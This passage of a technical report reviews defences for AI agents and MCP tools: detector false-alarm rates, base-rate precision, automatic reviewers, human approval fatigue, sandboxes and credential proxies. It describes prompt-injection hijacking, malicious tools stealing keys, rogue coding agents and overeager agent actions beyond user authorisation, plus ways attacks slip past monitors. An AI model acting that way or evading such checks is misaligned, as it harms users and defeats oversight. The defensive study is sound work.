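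In these tests the researchers knew which backup was clean. A real defender may discover on Friday that the agent has been following a strange instruction, without knowing when it entered the memory file. Thursday's backup may contain the instruction too, and Monday's may be clean but lack what the agent has legitimately learned since. AIDE could list the days the file changed, but someone would still have to read the changes to find the harmful one.

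Rolling back too far discards more harmless changes in some kinds of work than in others. Across 236 harmless sessions, the agent changed an average of 0.15 of its own files per session when coding, but 2.09 when carrying out system operations. Multiplying these averages by the number of sessions in a week would not give the week's losses, because several sessions may change the same file. Repairing only the harmful line would avoid most of the loss, but the study did not test that.

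### Agents and ordinary developer software

Canale and Soulis found a similar problem on Windows in their November 2026 study of unsanctioned agents, which employees run without approval from their IT department. Their software detects agents rather than malicious tools, so flagging a harmless coding assistant would count as a correct detection. The test included no attacks on agents, but the study is relevant because it measured whether behaviour distinguishes agents from ordinary developer software.

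Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents that connected to AI services or local models. Most of the agents also ran shell commands. For three agents, they built a "behavioural twin", a program with the same script and pattern of activity that contacted an ordinary service instead. For example, one agent contacted Anthropic, and its twin contacted the public index of Python packages. Six other harmless workloads included installing packages, downloading code and building programs.

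They then tested two behavioural rules. The first flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. It caught 9 of the 12 agents but also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads. The second applied the same test to any program and caught 10 agents, with the same number of false alarms. Both rules inevitably flagged all three twins, which the researchers had designed to match the agents. The fourth false alarm is stronger evidence against the rules because it was an ordinary npm package installation, which downloads files and runs commands much as an agent does. On a researcher's own workstation, the second rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows file manager.

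Canale and Soulis's own program, Agent Detector, also identifies the remote service. With a standard user's permissions, it caught all 12 agents in most of the five repetitions and flagged none of the harmless workloads. These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers had corrected two of the program's rules after seeing earlier results on the same test, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. For many AI services, the program relies on Windows' temporary list of recently used web addresses, where entries expired after at most five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one connection open. In another test, only 15 of 40 scans at random times caught an intermittently active agent.

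More detailed behavioural measurements might still separate agents from other software. For example, a language model sends its answer in small pieces, and an agent often runs a command as soon as the answer ends. Canale and Soulis did not test such timing patterns. Even if these patterns could identify agents, they would not show whether someone had hijacked one.

### Can a language model interpret a server's logs?

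A language model can read a log's contents and might recognise an attack that fixed rules miss. Fu, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Infer Risk Information From MCP Server System Logs?*, first posted in 2025. They defined nine kinds of risk, including data theft, hidden communication and delayed attacks, and had ten language models write 1,800 artificial logs, half risky and half harmless but deliberately similar. They told the models to write logs that required at least eight steps of reasoning and included irrelevant details as distractions.

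The test agent used harmless dummy MCP servers to answer 471 user requests. Each time it called a tool, it received a randomly chosen log with the response, and had to issue a warning if the log indicated a risk. The results, averaged over three runs, include:

| Model | Recall | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 28% |
| Doubao-1.5 | 53% | 2% |
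| Llama-3.1-8B, without extra training | 19% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on example answers | 81% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after further reinforcement learning | 81% | 14% |

Grok-4 flagged nearly every log as risky, so it caught all the risky ones but raised many false alarms. Doubao-1.5 rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost half the risks. The small Llama model had the best overall accuracy, 83%, after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct classifications. The general models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

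The larger problem is that no real server produced these logs. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that logs written by language models may be biased and lack variety, and that a random log has no connection to the tool response it is paired with. They held back logs from two of the ten models for the test, so the Llama model could not memorise the answers. It may still have learned how language models write about attacks, which would help much less with real logs. A malicious server could also falsify its own log. Repeating the test with kernel records of real attacks, collected outside the server's control, would be more informative.

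### Single-purpose tools and general shells

Most measurements of false alarms concern agents that can run arbitrary commands. They support Magallon's objection to simple baselines, since stide flagged 97% of harmless sessions and general rules about processes and connections confused agents with ordinary software. Some detection may still be possible for such agents, because King and colleagues' trained detectors found useful signals in system calls. The evidence does not confirm Magallon's claim that rules for known dangerous actions catch them reliably. Falco's default rules performed about as well as guessing in one study, and its rule for the agent's own files missed 22% of attacks in another. Neither study tested the kind of credential rule that Magallon proposes.

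Profiling could plausibly work for single-purpose tools, but there is less direct evidence for it. Hofmeyr and colleagues built a compact profile of a mail program, but their work predates AI agents. TraceAegis suits fixed workflows, but it uses tool calls rather than system calls. Hirschberg reports no detection or false-alarm rates for ARMO's profiles. King and colleagues tampered with 31 real MCP servers, but their detectors scored whole sessions, which mixed a server's system calls with those of the agent's other tools. None of these studies gave each single-purpose MCP server its own system-call baseline and counted false alarms over weeks of normal use.

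Defenders could run such a test on local MCP servers. If a weather server opens a private key, that is a clear warning, but a shell that opens the same key may only be logging in to another machine at the user's request.

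## How many alerts are real, and when should one stop the tool?

Most tests of agent detectors use data in which attacks are common. Attacks are probably rare in normal use, so even a detector that catches most of them can raise mostly false alerts.

### From recall to precision

Suppose that an organisation runs N agent sessions, that a share π of them contain an attack, and that its detector has recall r and false-positive rate f. The detector flags Nπr attacked sessions and N(1 − π)f harmless ones. Precision is the number of attacked sessions flagged divided by all sessions flagged, and N cancels out:

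precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take 10,000 sessions a day, of which 10 contain an attack. Zavrak measured a recall of 0.77 and a false-positive rate of 0.107 for a graph network that reads the content of tool calls. With those rates, the detector flags:

- 10 × 0.77 = 7.7 attacked sessions
- 9,990 × 0.107 = 1,069 harmless sessions

Precision is 7.7 / 1,076.7, or 0.7%, so about one alert in 140 is real. At five minutes an alert, checking them all would take 90 hours of work a day. This low precision would not have shown up in Zavrak's own data, because attacks made up 86% of those sessions. At that share, the same two rates give a precision of 98%.

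For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag equal numbers of attacked and harmless sessions. That requires a false-positive rate of 7.7 / 9,990, or about 0.08%. The measured rate is 139 times as high. Improving recall to catch all ten attacks would raise precision only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

A false-positive rate of 0.08% is also hard to verify. If a detector flags none of n harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Verifying a rate of 0.08% would take about 3,900 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested Skynet on 562 harmless sessions, and the study of attacks on agents' own files used 60.

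The figure of 10 attacks a day is an assumption, and nobody knows what share of sessions contain an attack at a typical company. If one session in ten did, 44% of the same detector's alerts would be real.

### Older arguments about false alarms

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about computer security in general. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

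Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person would tolerate. There were no experiments on security staff, so the paper relies on research into the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson notes that a good time for an intruder to try to get past a building's alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

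Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why researchers kept proposing anomaly detectors based on machine learning while few organisations used them. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising examples like those it was trained on than at finding something new, which is what an anomaly detector trained on normal activity has to do. They added that normal network traffic is extremely varied, that errors have serious consequences, and that an operator cannot tell from a report of unusual activity whether the activity is harmful. These objections seem to apply to agents too, whose normal work is at least as varied as network traffic.

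### Precision in tests of agent detectors

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues examined whether eleven evaluations of agent detectors dealt with these problems. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that mixed them with normal sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test the detector on data from a second source. Abbasi and colleagues did not search for evaluations systematically, so they may have missed better ones.

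Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain's collection of artificial sessions. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, and calculated precision assuming that 2% of sessions contained an attack. The detector that counted calls to each tool had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 0.076, so it would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. The detector that read tool names in order had a precision of 0.238, but it caught only 68% of the attacks in the test data.

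Precision also depended on the mix of harmless sessions. AgentDrift's harmless sessions include ordinary ones and "hard negatives", which contain content that resembles an attack. The call-counting detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A team whose agents routinely handle passwords or reports of phishing could therefore get many more false alerts than it would expect from a published test.

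### Unfamiliar tools and unfamiliar data

Tool names help a detector less as an organisation adds new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured this by hiding a growing share of the names during testing. When about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools, the call-counting detector was almost level with one that used only general measurements, such as session length. When every tool was unfamiliar, the ranking had reversed. The general-measurement detector had an AUROC of 0.830, the call-counting detector had 0.787, and the order-based detector had gone from best to worst.

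The order-based detector's threshold also failed, and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The detector represents every unfamiliar tool by the same "unknown" code, but no training session contained an unknown tool, so it never learned to interpret that code. When the researchers replaced a random fifth of the tool names with the code during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, and the AUROC fell only to 0.794.

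The detectors failed more seriously on new data. Abbasi and colleagues had trained them on AgentDrift and then tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of commercial models on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The call-counting detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

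Detectors of the same kinds could recognise the hijacked runs when they were trained on other AgentDojo tasks, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996. But some of that success is probably an artefact, because five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. The two benchmarks have different tools, tasks, models and methods of attack, so the study cannot show which difference made the detectors fail. A company should still expect to test a detector on its own sessions before relying on it.

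AlignmentCheck, Meta's language-model monitor, did much better on AgentDojo. It compares the agent's tool calls with the user's request, but does not read the tools' responses. Abbasi and colleagues used Meta's published instructions without training the monitor on either benchmark. The AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Using the monitor's own rule for raising an alert, they found:

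| Model | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The 32% is the most encouraging figure, but it comes from only 392 harmless runs and could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%. Meta had also evaluated the instructions on AgentDojo, which may have made them look better there. If there were one attack in 1,000 sessions, the same rates would give a precision of about 2%.

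These figures leave out 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which an attack failed to achieve its goal. AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of them with Llama and 6.3% with Claude. Such alerts are false if the aim is to find hijacked agents, but a security team would probably want to know that someone had planted instructions.

### Ways to reduce false alerts

Sommer and Paxson recommended narrowing what a detector has to cover, and one way to do this is to build a separate profile for each tool or kind of work. Evidence that this helps is modest so far. In the study of attacks on agents' own files, separate profiles for each kind of work still flagged 12% of harmless sessions. A single-purpose tool should have a tighter profile, but false alarms from many profiles add up. If a session uses ten tools and each profile wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless uses, about 1% of harmless sessions will trigger an alert, or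 100 false alerts a day in the worked case.

Defenders can also write fixed rules for actions that are never legitimate. If these rules fire in 3 of the 10 attacked sessions and in 1 of the 9,990 harmless ones, they miss most attacks, but three out of four alerts are real.

Broad rules raise too many false alarms. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on sessions in which a coding agent either did its task faithfully or went rogue, for example by stealing data or installing a backdoor. A set of 847 text patterns based on public security rules caught 86.1% of the rogue sessions but also flagged 77.8% of the faithful ones. A set of 23 policies, including a ban on contacting unlisted domains, flagged 24.1% of the rogue sessions and 25.0% of the faithful ones, which is no better than chance. A rule is more likely to work if it covers something that one particular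 tool never needs to do, such as a weather server opening a private key.

Ranking alerts lets a team with time for 20 a day start with the 20 highest scores. This helps only if real attacks score near the top, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. Average precision is a more useful measure. An analyst reads down the ranked list and, at each attack, notes what share of the sessions read so far were attacks. Average precision is the mean of these shares. For Abbasi and colleagues' order-based detector, it was 0.265 when 1% of sessions contained an attack, against about 0.01 for a random ranking. Attackers who know how the scores work can still try to stay low on the list.

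### A second review of each alert

A second detector can check alerts before they reach a person, but it has to be very accurate. The worked case has 7.7 real alerts and 1,069 false ones. If the second detector keeps 90% of the real alerts, or about 7, it can let through only about 7 false ones for half of the remaining alerts to be real. It must therefore dismiss more than 99% of the false alerts.

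The best operational evidence comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic reviewer for the coding agent's actions. A fast first check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a second check reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The second check dismissed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed some correct alarms, which raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

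If a second check were as effective as Anthropic's reviewer, it would reduce the alerts in the worked case to about 7 real ones and 50 false ones. A precision of 12% is still low, but a small team could read 57 alerts a day. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's reviewer judges individual actions and mostly looks for an agent's own mistakes.

The false alarm rate also depends on which cases the first stage passes to the second. Felicia and colleagues tested a combination in which the text patterns decided the high-confidence cases and only uncertain ones went to a language model. It wrongly flagged 44.4% of faithful sessions, compared with 5.6% for the language model alone. The patterns were often wrong in high-confidence cases, which the language model never reviewed. Anthropic's second check avoids that problem because it examines every action the first one flags.

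Language models have had mixed results when reviewing system records. *HIDBench* (2026) reports an average precision of 0.893 and a false-positive rate of 0.008% across several models on DARPA-E3, a public dataset of staged attacks. This false-positive rate is well below the 0.08% in the worked case, but the two are not directly comparable because the DARPA-E3 records came from whole computers rather than agent sessions. The trade-off between precision and false alarms became harder on more complex data, where attacks are more mixed up with normal activity.

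*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models explained real attacks fairly accurately but also flagged a lot of harmless activity, especially when it involved unusual names or high volumes. A behavioural baseline flags much the same things, so a language model that reviews its alerts may repeat its mistakes. Similarly, when Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to check their labels, it misjudged the hard negatives. Records from other systems could provide more independent evidence.

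### Alerts that come in time

A detector that needs the finished session, as Zavrak's does, can't stop a theft. Felicia and colleagues therefore checked, for each rogue session a detector flagged, whether the first alert came at the first harmful step or within the next three steps. The language-model reviewer's first alert fell within that window in 89% of the rogue sessions it flagged, and it usually flagged the harmful step itself, before the action ran.

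The 847 text patterns achieved it in only 23%, about the same as choosing a step at random. On average, their first alert came five steps before the agent had done anything wrong. Their 86.1% recall was misleading because, in most of the sessions counted as detected, the alert was a false alarm that happened to precede a real attack.

The language model did less well on data theft (78%) and attempts to gain extra permissions (72%). Language models generated all the sessions, and the rogue behaviour came from the agent, not from planted instructions. The main test contained only 108 faithful sessions, and the reviewer wrongly flagged six of them. At those rates, if one session in 1,000 were an attack, less than 2% of alerts would be real.

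### Blocking, pausing or reviewing later

A defender can respond to suspicious activity before or after it happens:

| Response | Delay | Harm prevented | Cost of a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the call automatically | A short check before the call runs | The effects of the blocked call | A retry, or an unfinished task if there is no other way to do it |
| Pause for a person's approval | Until someone answers | The effects of the call, if the person recognises the danger | An interruption, and less attention to later requests |
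| Review the session later | None for the agent | Only further harm, such as a second theft | An analyst's time |

Whether to stop a call depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake as well as on precision. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that stopping the call would prevent, and C the loss from stopping a harmless call. Stopping is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if H is more than (1 − p)/p times C.

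In the worked case, (1 − p)/p is 139. If a wrongly blocked agent loses two minutes finding another way to do its task, blocking is worthwhile when it prevents damage equivalent to more than about 4.6 hours of work. The theft of a company's passwords would easily do more damage than that. A detector that would overwhelm human analysts can therefore still be useful for automatic blocking, if it works before the call runs and a wrong block does little harm. If a wrong block holds up a hospital's prescriptions, C is much larger, and the detector needs much higher precision.

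*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the same problem for intruders in computer systems. Acting on every signal wastes effort when attackers are rare, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. Waiting for more evidence makes sense when an intruder is slowly exploring a network, but an agent can give away a password in a single tool call.

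### People as reviewers

Claude Code users approve almost every action they are asked about, so requiring a person's approval for each one may be less careful than it seems. Anthropic put the share approved at about 93% in May 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own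 files, but that does not easily explain why they refused less often as the prompts accumulated.

People seem to pay more attention when questions are less frequent and more substantial. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans when asked to approve them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that an organisation should save human approval for a few important decisions. Confining the agent can reduce the number of actions that need approval.

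### How well automatic blocking works

Claude Code's automatic reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the tools' responses, which might contain planted instructions. When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person, or shuts down if nobody is present.

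Anthropic reports that the reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions before they ran. An overeager action, such as deleting remote copies of code after a request to tidy up, goes beyond what the user authorised. The test contained only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

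It also blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. If errors are independent, a session with 100 reviewed calls therefore has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. The agent usually needs only one more attempt after a block, but this error rate would be intolerable if every block ended the session. At one customer, about 10% of sessions contained a block, whether justified or not.

Results on deliberate attacks are harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models with the reviewer switched on. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test mainly shows that the models resisted those attacks. It provides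 little evidence of how many attacks the reviewer would catch if an agent were hijacked.

Like any check on tool calls, the reviewer would miss theft by a tool's own code, as in postmark-mcp. If an attacker persuades the user to type the harmful instructions, a reviewer that judges actions by the user's intentions may not flag the resulting actions. Anthropic has since added rules against sending secrets or code to outside destinations, which the reviewer is designed to enforce even when the user requests the transfer.

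### Stopping the call, the session or the tool

Reviewing a session afterwards lets a defender consider everything that happened in it without interrupting legitimate work. The review can't recover stolen data, but the defender can still replace stolen passwords, restore files and prevent a repeat. It requires a record of the whole session, because the log entry for the theft may show only an authorised call, as Anthropic warns.

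It therefore seems best to automatically block actions that are irreversible or have no legitimate purpose, ask a person about a few consequential decisions, and review the remaining alerts later, riskiest first. An alert with a 0.7% chance of being real may justify blocking one call, but it would rarely justify disabling a tool for all its users.

When the evidence is stronger, the response should depend on whether the tool or the agent is the source of the malicious activity. If a tool's own process opens a private key without a request from the agent, the defender should disable that version of the tool for all users. If a hijacked agent asks a legitimate file reader to open the key, the defender should stop the session, because the agent could still try a command shell if only the file reader were disabled.

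## What does a sandbox confine, and what can still leave it?

A sandbox limits the damage when a detector misses an attack, because its restrictions hold regardless of what instructions the program or agent has received. A defender can sandbox a single tool, the commands an agent runs, or the whole agent.

A sandbox's protection depends on how hard its barrier is to escape and on what its policy lets a program do without escaping. Many data thefts require no escape, because the data leaves through a connection that the policy allows.

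### One file read and one connection in five kinds of sandbox

Suppose an attacker has altered a local weather tool. When the user asks for a forecast, the tool also tries to open the user's private key and connect to an unknown host. Without a sandbox, the computer's kernel allows both actions because the tool runs under the user's account.

Operating systems have built-in ways to restrict a single process. On macOS, Seatbelt attaches a list of rules to the tool's process. The tool's request to open the key still goes to the computer's own kernel, which checks the rules and denies it. On Linux, bubblewrap starts the tool with a private view of the file system that includes only chosen folders, so the kernel reports that the key doesn't exist. Both can also block network access. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes how Anthropic's sandbox combines such limits with a proxy, a relay outside the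 sandbox that filters connections by domain name.

A container has its own files, which come from a prepared image, plus any folders the user mounts (makes visible inside it). The key isn't there, so the file request fails. But the computer's kernel still handles every request, and a flaw in the kernel could let the tool escape. The tool can probably reach the unknown host, because containers normally have internet access unless someone restricts it with firewall rules.

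gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the computer's own kernel. Docker, a company that makes container software, describes the steps. A component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own code for files, memory and networking. If the tool asks for the key, the Sentry finds no such file in the container and returns an error. If the tool asks for its settings file, which does exist, the Sentry sends a heavily filtered request to the real kernel to read the disk. For a connection, the Sentry's network code prepares the traffic, and a firewall or proxy outside decides whether it can leave.

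A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its cloud customers' code, is a common choice. The tool's request for the key goes to the kernel inside the microVM, which searches a virtual disk and finds nothing. If a file is on the virtual disk, the kernel requests that part of the disk from Firecracker, which reads it from the host. Network traffic leaves through a virtual network card, which the host can connect to a proxy or leave out. *Tracekit Box* uses a direct channel between the microVM and the host, so the tool can reach only the services that the host offers on that channel.

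WebAssembly restricts the program's instructions. Developers compile the tool into a portable format, and a program called a runtime executes it. The compiled code cannot make system calls and can only call functions that the runtime supplies. If the runtime supplies a function for opening files in the tool's own folder and none for networking, the tool can neither open the key nor contact the unknown host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies this as language-level isolation because the boundary lies in the runtime.

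WebAssembly can also support more than small tools. Willison (2026) released three prototypes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that run a coding agent's commands in a Linux environment with access only to chosen folders and hosts. One uses WebAssembly, another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses the virtual machine software QEMU.

### How much of the host remains exposed

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran the same workloads in five sandbox products and counted the different system calls that reached the host's kernel. For a task that repeatedly loaded two Python data libraries, the count was 62 for the container product, 41 for gVisor, and 25, 13 and 8 for the three microVM products. They also ran 28 checks for host details that a program inside the sandbox could discover, such as the host's total memory. The container revealed ten, gVisor two, and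 each microVM one or none.

The product started its containers in a privileged mode that switches off several of Linux's usual protections, which probably explains part of the container's poor result. A low count does not guarantee safety either, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that products with a narrow connection to the host did not always have fewer published escape flaws.

Sandboxes also need prompt updates. Developers of the underlying software usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but one microVM product had used the same version for 471 days and another for 399. The container product had the weakest barrier but was up to date. No product fully met all four of the researchers' standards: resisting escape, hiding host details, working with extra protections, and updating promptly.

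Sandbox boundaries have failed in practice. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that several protections failed in four widely used agents.

### Start-up and running costs

Start-up time matters most when an agent runs many short commands. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, timed their own Linux process sandbox on a command that prints a line of text. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. Docker took roughly a quarter of a second in total, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. An agent that ran 30 commands a minute would lose about 0.15 seconds of each minute with Sandlock, but almost 8 seconds if it started a new Docker container for each command.

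Wang and Zheng also ran the database program Redis and sent it 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients. Redis handled as many requests per second in Sandlock as with no sandbox, within the margin of noise, and about 76% as many in Docker. Sandlock's makers measured these rates on one workstation, so other machines could give different ratios. Sandlock shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

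gVisor slows down file reads and new connections. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, reports on nine agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added 2–5 ms to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower. The agents waited 500–3,000 ms for each response from the model, so the extra connection time made little difference. The slower reads would matter more for a tool that searches large folders.

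*Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already started, can reduce this to a few milliseconds. However, *SpecBox* (2026) notes that an MCP client still has to connect to the server and discover its tools.

A snapshot also needs to contain the right software. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 15,000 scripts to plan a set of small snapshots, each suited to some of the scripts that agents are likely to run. These snapshots started 3 to 22 times as fast as existing methods that used the same amount of storage.

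Containers need little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that a container uses about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at peak, and estimates that 512 of them would take up 5% of a large server's memory. MicroVMs need more, so the AI company DeepSeek's system for training agents, described in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), matches the sandbox to the task. Containers suit most work on code repositories, microVMs provide stronger isolation, and full virtual machines are for tasks that need a particular operating system or a simulated phone.

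| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Measured cost | Suitable tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | About 5 ms to start a one-line command (Wang and Zheng) | Short, frequent commands on a developer's computer |
| Container | The kernel | About 44 times Sandlock's total time for the same command (Wang and Zheng) | Build tools and MCP servers that stay running |
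| gVisor | A filtered part of the kernel | 2–5 ms per new connection; sequential reads 20–40% slower (Maiti) | Untrusted code that makes few heavy file reads |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | Low hundreds of milliseconds to start (*Tracekit Box*) | Untrusted code that needs a complete Linux system |
| WebAssembly | The runtime and the functions it supplies | No comparable measurement | Tools that developers can compile for it |

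Over a whole task, model calls often take more time than the sandbox. *Airlock* (2026) compares its own sandbox with an existing one, NVIDIA's OpenShell, on tasks for the OpenClaw agent. With the new sandbox, local processing took 33% longer (20.7 seconds instead of 15.5), but the whole task took only 7% longer (91.4 seconds instead of 85.7). Model calls took up more than 70% of the total in both cases. Because OpenShell is also a sandbox, these figures don't measure how much time a sandbox adds to an unprotected agent.

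### Mounted folders and credentials

A sandbox does not protect the folders the user mounts in it. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs, automatically mounts the folder the user starts it from. This is convenient, but Prasakis accepts that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in that folder. Project folders often contain passwords and access keys as well as code.

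Read-only access prevents an agent from damaging files but not from stealing their contents. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, lets users mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Sandlock can also store an agent's changes separately until the user accepts or discards them.

Credentials are safer outside the sandbox. Maiti found 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file, and a file of stored credentials that every program on another agent's machine could read. The company's new design puts the keys in a separate container with a credential proxy. A request then takes four steps:

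1. The agent sends the request to the proxy without a key.
2. The proxy checks the destination, the size of the request and how often the agent has made requests.
3. If the request is acceptable, the proxy adds the key and forwards it to the service.
4. The proxy returns the service's response to the agent.

A hijacked agent never receives the key, so it can't send the key to an attacker, but it can still misuse the service in ways the proxy's rules allow. SideKernel uses a similar proxy on the host. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with limited rights for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

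In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) applies the same principle to agents that manage servers. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The agent's code runs in a sandbox that contains no credentials, and the agent can change the servers only through tools behind a gateway. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well this works or how much overhead it adds.

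Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent can read private data, read untrusted text and contact outside addresses in the same session. Wang and Zheng propose splitting a task into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that text. The developer still has to choose a safe split, and a hijacked stage can pass misleading data to the next one.

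### Egress control through a proxy

Egress control sets which outside addresses a program can contact and what it can send. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking all outgoing traffic except to a short list of hosts, typically the gateway and the model provider. The list should contain host names, because the IP address behind a name can change. Wang and Zheng point out that several services can also share one IP address, so a rule that allows the address for one service may also allow an attacker's.

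In the weather example, the sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the tool has to send its requests through the proxy. The proxy checks the host's name against its list, forwards requests to the weather service and refuses those to the unknown host. It also logs the refusal, which is useful to the defender.

To inspect encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it, and the program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. Sandlock offers this as an option. Its rules can then limit which types of request the tool can make and which parts of the service it can reach, for example by allowing it to fetch forecasts but not upload files. The tool could still hide a few bytes of a stolen key in each forecast request.

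### How AgentBound confines an MCP server

*AgentBound* applies folder, credential and network limits to each MCP server separately. It uses a language model to draft the server's manifest, which lists the permissions the server requires. The model reads the code and documentation five times, each time listing the permissions that the server seems to need, with a reason for each. A stronger model then compares the five drafts with the code and writes the final version. Both models have to choose from a fixed list of permissions, which the researchers adapted mainly from Android's.

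AgentBound then starts the server in a Docker container with no permissions and adds those that the manifest lists and the user approves. It mounts the approved folders and passes in the approved environment variables, which are settings that often contain access keys. Firewall rules allow connections only to the approved hosts.

AgentBound's network rules have two weaknesses. It installs the server's package before applying them, so the installation has unrestricted network access. It also looks up each approved host's IP address only once, at start-up. The tool may stop working if that address changes, and it can also reach any other services that share the address.

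The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 of them to check the results. Of these developers, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, 4 were still discussing it, and 71 did not reply. The published accuracy of 80.9% is based only on the 21 who accepted or rejected the manifest. With so few answers, the true share of correct manifests could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%.

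In a second check, two researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 permissions (96.4%). This figure overstates their quality because many decisions are easy, such as whether a database tool needs a camera. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched exactly. Most of the errors left out a permission, which would stop part of the tool from working but would not expose the user.

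In tests, a malicious server built to steal a private key succeeded without a sandbox. It could read the key but not send it when the network was blocked, and it could not read the key when its file access was restricted. AgentBound also stopped altered map and weather servers from contacting a new host. It did not stop an attack in which a tool description told the agent to redirect a cryptocurrency payment through another tool, or an attack on a database the server had permission to use.

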